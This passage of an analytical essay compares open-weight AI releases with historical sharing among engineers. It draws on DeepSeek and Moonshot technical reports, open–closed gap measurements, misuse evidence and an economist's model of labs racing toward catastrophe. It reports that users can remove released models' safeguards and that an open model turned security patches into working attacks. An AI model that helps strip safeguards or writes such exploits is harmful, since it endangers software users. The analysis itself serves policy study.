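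Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, comes closer to Allen's mechanism, although he does not mention Allen either. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) attributes much of AI's progress to "frictionless reproducibility", David Donoho's name for a culture in which researchers share tasks, code and benchmarks. He traces this practice to work on digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s. A shared benchmark let researchers see whose method worked best, as published duty figures did for Cornish engineers. However, Recht's researchers were competing for the best score, while Allen asked why firms competing for customers would share.

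Recht considers open weights only a first step and wants the data, code and training process opened as well. He predicts that if a model as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 were fully open, outsiders would learn within months to train it a thousand times more efficiently. This is more a hope than a forecast, and it depends on somebody supplying the first working version, a condition Raymond set earlier. Recht thinks the people and the data can be found but that computing power will be hard to get, and he proposes pooling donated and idle machines.

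Four days later, Kelkar (2026) replied in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that people who share the same means may want different ends. His history starts with early computers and Unix, which AT&T licensed to university laboratories for $150 to $800 because the company had no idea what else to do with it. He argues that the free-software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers, so supporters of open AI need to decide whom they want to free. Agreement may matter less than he fears. In Cleveland, engineers wanted reputations and owners wanted valuable ore, yet they shared for a quarter of a century without having to settle the difference. The Homebrew members had much more in common, but they stopped sharing once they were selling competing computers.

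## Does open-weight AI meet the conditions that made sharing work?

The Cleveland iron makers shared their knowledge but not their furnaces. By contrast, an AI developer that releases only its weights gives away a working product while withholding much of what a rival would need to know to build one.

In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that looks after the term "open source". None included the data recipe the definition requires. The count evidently leaves out some smaller projects, because Mozilla also praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since according to Lambert, Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

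Developers withhold some information partly because of competition. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, found organisations reluctant to disclose details of their training methods that could help competitors. But many do publish technical reports on their designs, and these come much closer to what Allen described.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot built on each other

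DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with many small networks ("experts"), only a few of which it uses for each token (a word or part of a word). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It also needs less memory to run because it compresses what it stores about earlier text.

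Seven months later Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares the model's design with V3's line by line. Moonshot kept DeepSeek's compression method, 61 layers and eight experts per token. It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the attention heads, which relate each token to earlier ones, from 128 to 64. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 54 percent more than V3, but uses slightly fewer for each token.

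Moonshot tested both changes on small models and published the results. A model that used one expert in 32, as DeepSeek's does, needed 15 percent more training computation to match the accuracy of a model that used one in 48. Doubling the number of attention heads reduced prediction error by 0.5 to 1.2 percent but raised the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83 percent. DeepSeek could therefore learn from a competitor's results that V3 probably had more heads than it needed.

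Knowledge also passed from Moonshot to DeepSeek. Moonshot trained K2 with Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights during training. Other researchers had introduced Muon in 2024, and Moonshot had refined it on an earlier model, Moonlight. When Moonshot scaled Muon up, some values inside a test model grew large enough to threaten the training run, so Moonshot added a correction called QK-Clip. In 2026 DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of its V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows several of the Moonlight settings, changes one step of the calculation, and omits QK-Clip because V4's new design prevents the problem in another way. It also credits OpenAI, among others, for a technique used in V4's attention heads.

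Other developers also built on this work. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines DeepSeek's compression method with 64 heads, a number its developers chose partly because of Moonshot's results. Moonshot has since used an even smaller share of its experts. *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of its 896 experts, or one in 56.

Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's design for K2 is collective invention in Allen's sense. The reports mattered more than the weights because Moonshot trained K2 from scratch, so it needed DeepSeek's design but not its weights. Neither company published its training data, and the K2 report only outlines the data used for K2.

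### The conditions compared

The entries on AI in this table are inferences from the historical cases.

| Condition | Iron, steam and looms | Open-weight AI | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain design without good theory | Engineers learned by building | Developers learn by training, but can test on small models first | Mostly |
| Engineers' reputation and mobility | Known engineers worked for many firms | Reports name contributors, but companies sign them | Partly |
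| Complementary assets | Ore and shares in several mines | Chips, cloud services and applications | For some firms |
| Experiments paid for by ordinary investment | Firms needed new furnaces anyway | Developers also pay for separate research | Partly |
| Coexistence with a costlier alternative | Older methods set the price | Closed models cost more but are also better | Partly |
| Competitive markets | Many firms, each too small to move the price | Many sellers of access, few developers of leading models | Partly |

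AI developers can't work out the best design from theory in advance. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey, finds that DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 share a basic layout, but it lists six possible changes to that layout on which the field hasn't reached a settled view. Cornish engineers were in much the same position after adopting Trevithick's engine. AI developers can try a change on a small model first, so they depend less on their rivals' results than the iron makers did. However, small tests don't reveal every problem, as Moonshot found with Muon.

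Reputation probably matters too. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that many machine-learning researchers trained in an academic tradition with strong norms of publication. DeepSeek lists its contributors by name, but an outsider can hardly tell from the list who made which choice, whereas a Cornish mine manager could look up whose engine had done best. AI specialists are scarce, so they can presumably change employers easily and take their knowledge with them. That would make secrets harder to keep, as they were in Cleveland.

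The comparison with ore is less straightforward. Amazon sells cloud computing and Nvidia sells chips, so both could gain if better free models led people to use more AI. But a better furnace saved coke and needed as much ore as before, whereas a more efficient model needs fewer chips for the same work. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 does 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor when handling a million tokens. Customers would have to use it almost four times as much before they needed more chips. One company also can't easily keep the gains to itself, because any cloud company can host an open model, and DeepSeek tested part of V4's software on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Companies that build applications have a simpler motive, since a cheaper model lowers their costs whoever made it. This condition explains least about start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have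 no comparable chip or cloud business.

Iron makers experimented on furnaces they needed to build anyway. AI developers also learn from the models they train for customers, but they pay for a good deal of separate research too. DeepSeek's estimate of $5.576 million for training V3, which assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour, excludes its earlier research and test runs. An AI company that publishes its findings therefore gives away research it paid for deliberately, which cost more to produce than knowledge gained as a by-product of ordinary building.

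### Price, quality and the gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, so the gap has moved up and down without clearly closing.

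Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both figures may be too small. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

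Since 2025, developers have moved both toward and away from open weights. Amazon followed OpenAI into open weights when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Mozilla's September edition reports that a major American laboratory had recently returned to open weights, which suggests that Meta may have reversed its April move to a closed model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have kept releasing weights throughout.

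In Bessen and Nuvolari's model, sharing costs a firm nothing as long as a costlier technology sets the price. Closed AI models cost more than open ones. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60 percent as much. But closed models are also better, and customers pay extra for that, whereas handwoven cloth was disappearing and was no better than cloth from a power loom.

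The historical model also requires a limit on expansion, a condition that AI fits poorly. Once an AI model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of running it. However, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold on 16 August, the first such rise that Mozilla found for an open model. A chip shortage might explain the rise, in which case AI would fit the historical model better than it appears to, at least for now.

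Customers switch between models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that the share of open models in one marketplace changes with their relative price and capability. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Google led in weekly requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it in August. OpenRouter's customers want to choose between models, so its figures probably overstate how competitive the wider market is. The coexistence model assumes that no company can influence prices, but the few companies that can afford to train a leading AI model are each large enough to do so.

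### Feedback that stays scattered

A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Although downloadable weights seem to fit this definition, *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that open releases will not provide a public good by themselves, because a model is useless without chips, further training and people to run it. Organisations that run their own copies also keep their users' questions and corrections, so no developer can learn from all of this feedback, whereas a closed developer collects it in one place. In Cornwall, *Lean's Engine Reporter* collected results from many engines and published them for everybody. The open-source paper proposes that governments fund shared computing and data for a similar purpose.

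The best objection to the paper's argument is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply, so users need neither chips nor engineers. The paper considers this and answers that hosts can close and companies can change their licences. That answer is weaker where the licence is permanent, because another host can take over the same weights. Hosting also addresses the feedback problem fairly well, since DeepSeek and Moonshot run their own services and can learn from their users. Open models have stayed within months of the closed leaders even though much other feedback is scattered.

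This may not last. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes a technical area that closed laboratories could come to dominate, possibly by training their models continuously on user feedback. If so, scattered feedback will matter much more than it has so far.

### Harm to outsiders

Allen's iron makers had little reason to worry about misuse, because furnace designs are much harder to use for harm than model weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that users can remove a released model's safeguards or train it to do harmful things, and that the developer can neither recall the copies nor make anyone install a safer version. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, but the paper argues that this will probably change as models become more capable, because their flaws take longer to understand and repair.

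Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, an open model from Zhipu, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing such attacks, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open model. In a multi-step scenario, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Defenders therefore have a few months to find and fix flaws with the stronger closed models before open models catch up, although the Firefox case shows that the fixes can themselves help attackers.

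Open release also has benefits. Outsiders can examine a model without asking its developer, and control over AI does not rest with a few companies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts this but argues that developers could provide much of the benefit in safer ways, such as by releasing a model in stages or giving approved researchers special access. But the company under scrutiny would usually decide who gets access, which weakens the proposal. The case for wider access is strongest for small models. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Withholding the most capable models would not affect these farmers.

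### Would publishing everything stop a race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a larger danger, that companies racing one another will lose control of AI. He models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching the end of this period sooner improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. Going more slowly gives safety research time to reduce the danger.

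Gan assumes that racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in his model so that the laboratories would choose that speed. He then used the model to calculate what would happen under a common rule that set the same research effort for every laboratory and maximised their joint payoff. They would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

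The difference comes from how much safety a laboratory requires in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory delays only if the hazard falls by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is *N* times *r* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it adds. The second is what it gains by beating its rivals. With three laboratories, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half, the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent. Their sum, 8.25 percent, is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

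If every laboratory publishes all its capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so the second term disappears. Each laboratory's research moves all of them forward together, so the laboratory bears the full hazard its research adds, and the first term shrinks to *r*. The laboratories then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

The common rule's effect depends heavily on the scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan treats shared research as the average of the laboratories' efforts, so three laboratories that pool their findings advance no faster than one working alone. In Cleveland, sharing was valuable because firms learned more from ten trials than from one. Accounting for this would change the 69-month figure, though the laboratories would still gain nothing by racing one another.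 The model also leaves out misuse, which publishing everything could make worse.

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of his ideal: they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the laboratories publish. A release of weights alone has all of these problems. The developer shares a finished model, often months after making the underlying discoveries, and leaves out much of how it trained the model. The best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American, so the findings would also have to cross a national border, which Gan's model does not include.

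Above all, the leading laboratories keep their best models closed. They can read what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish and still keep their lead, so the race continues. Open weights could even speed it up by helping another laboratory catch up. In Gan's model, two racing laboratories take about 28 months to get through the takeoff period, and adding a third cuts that to 18.
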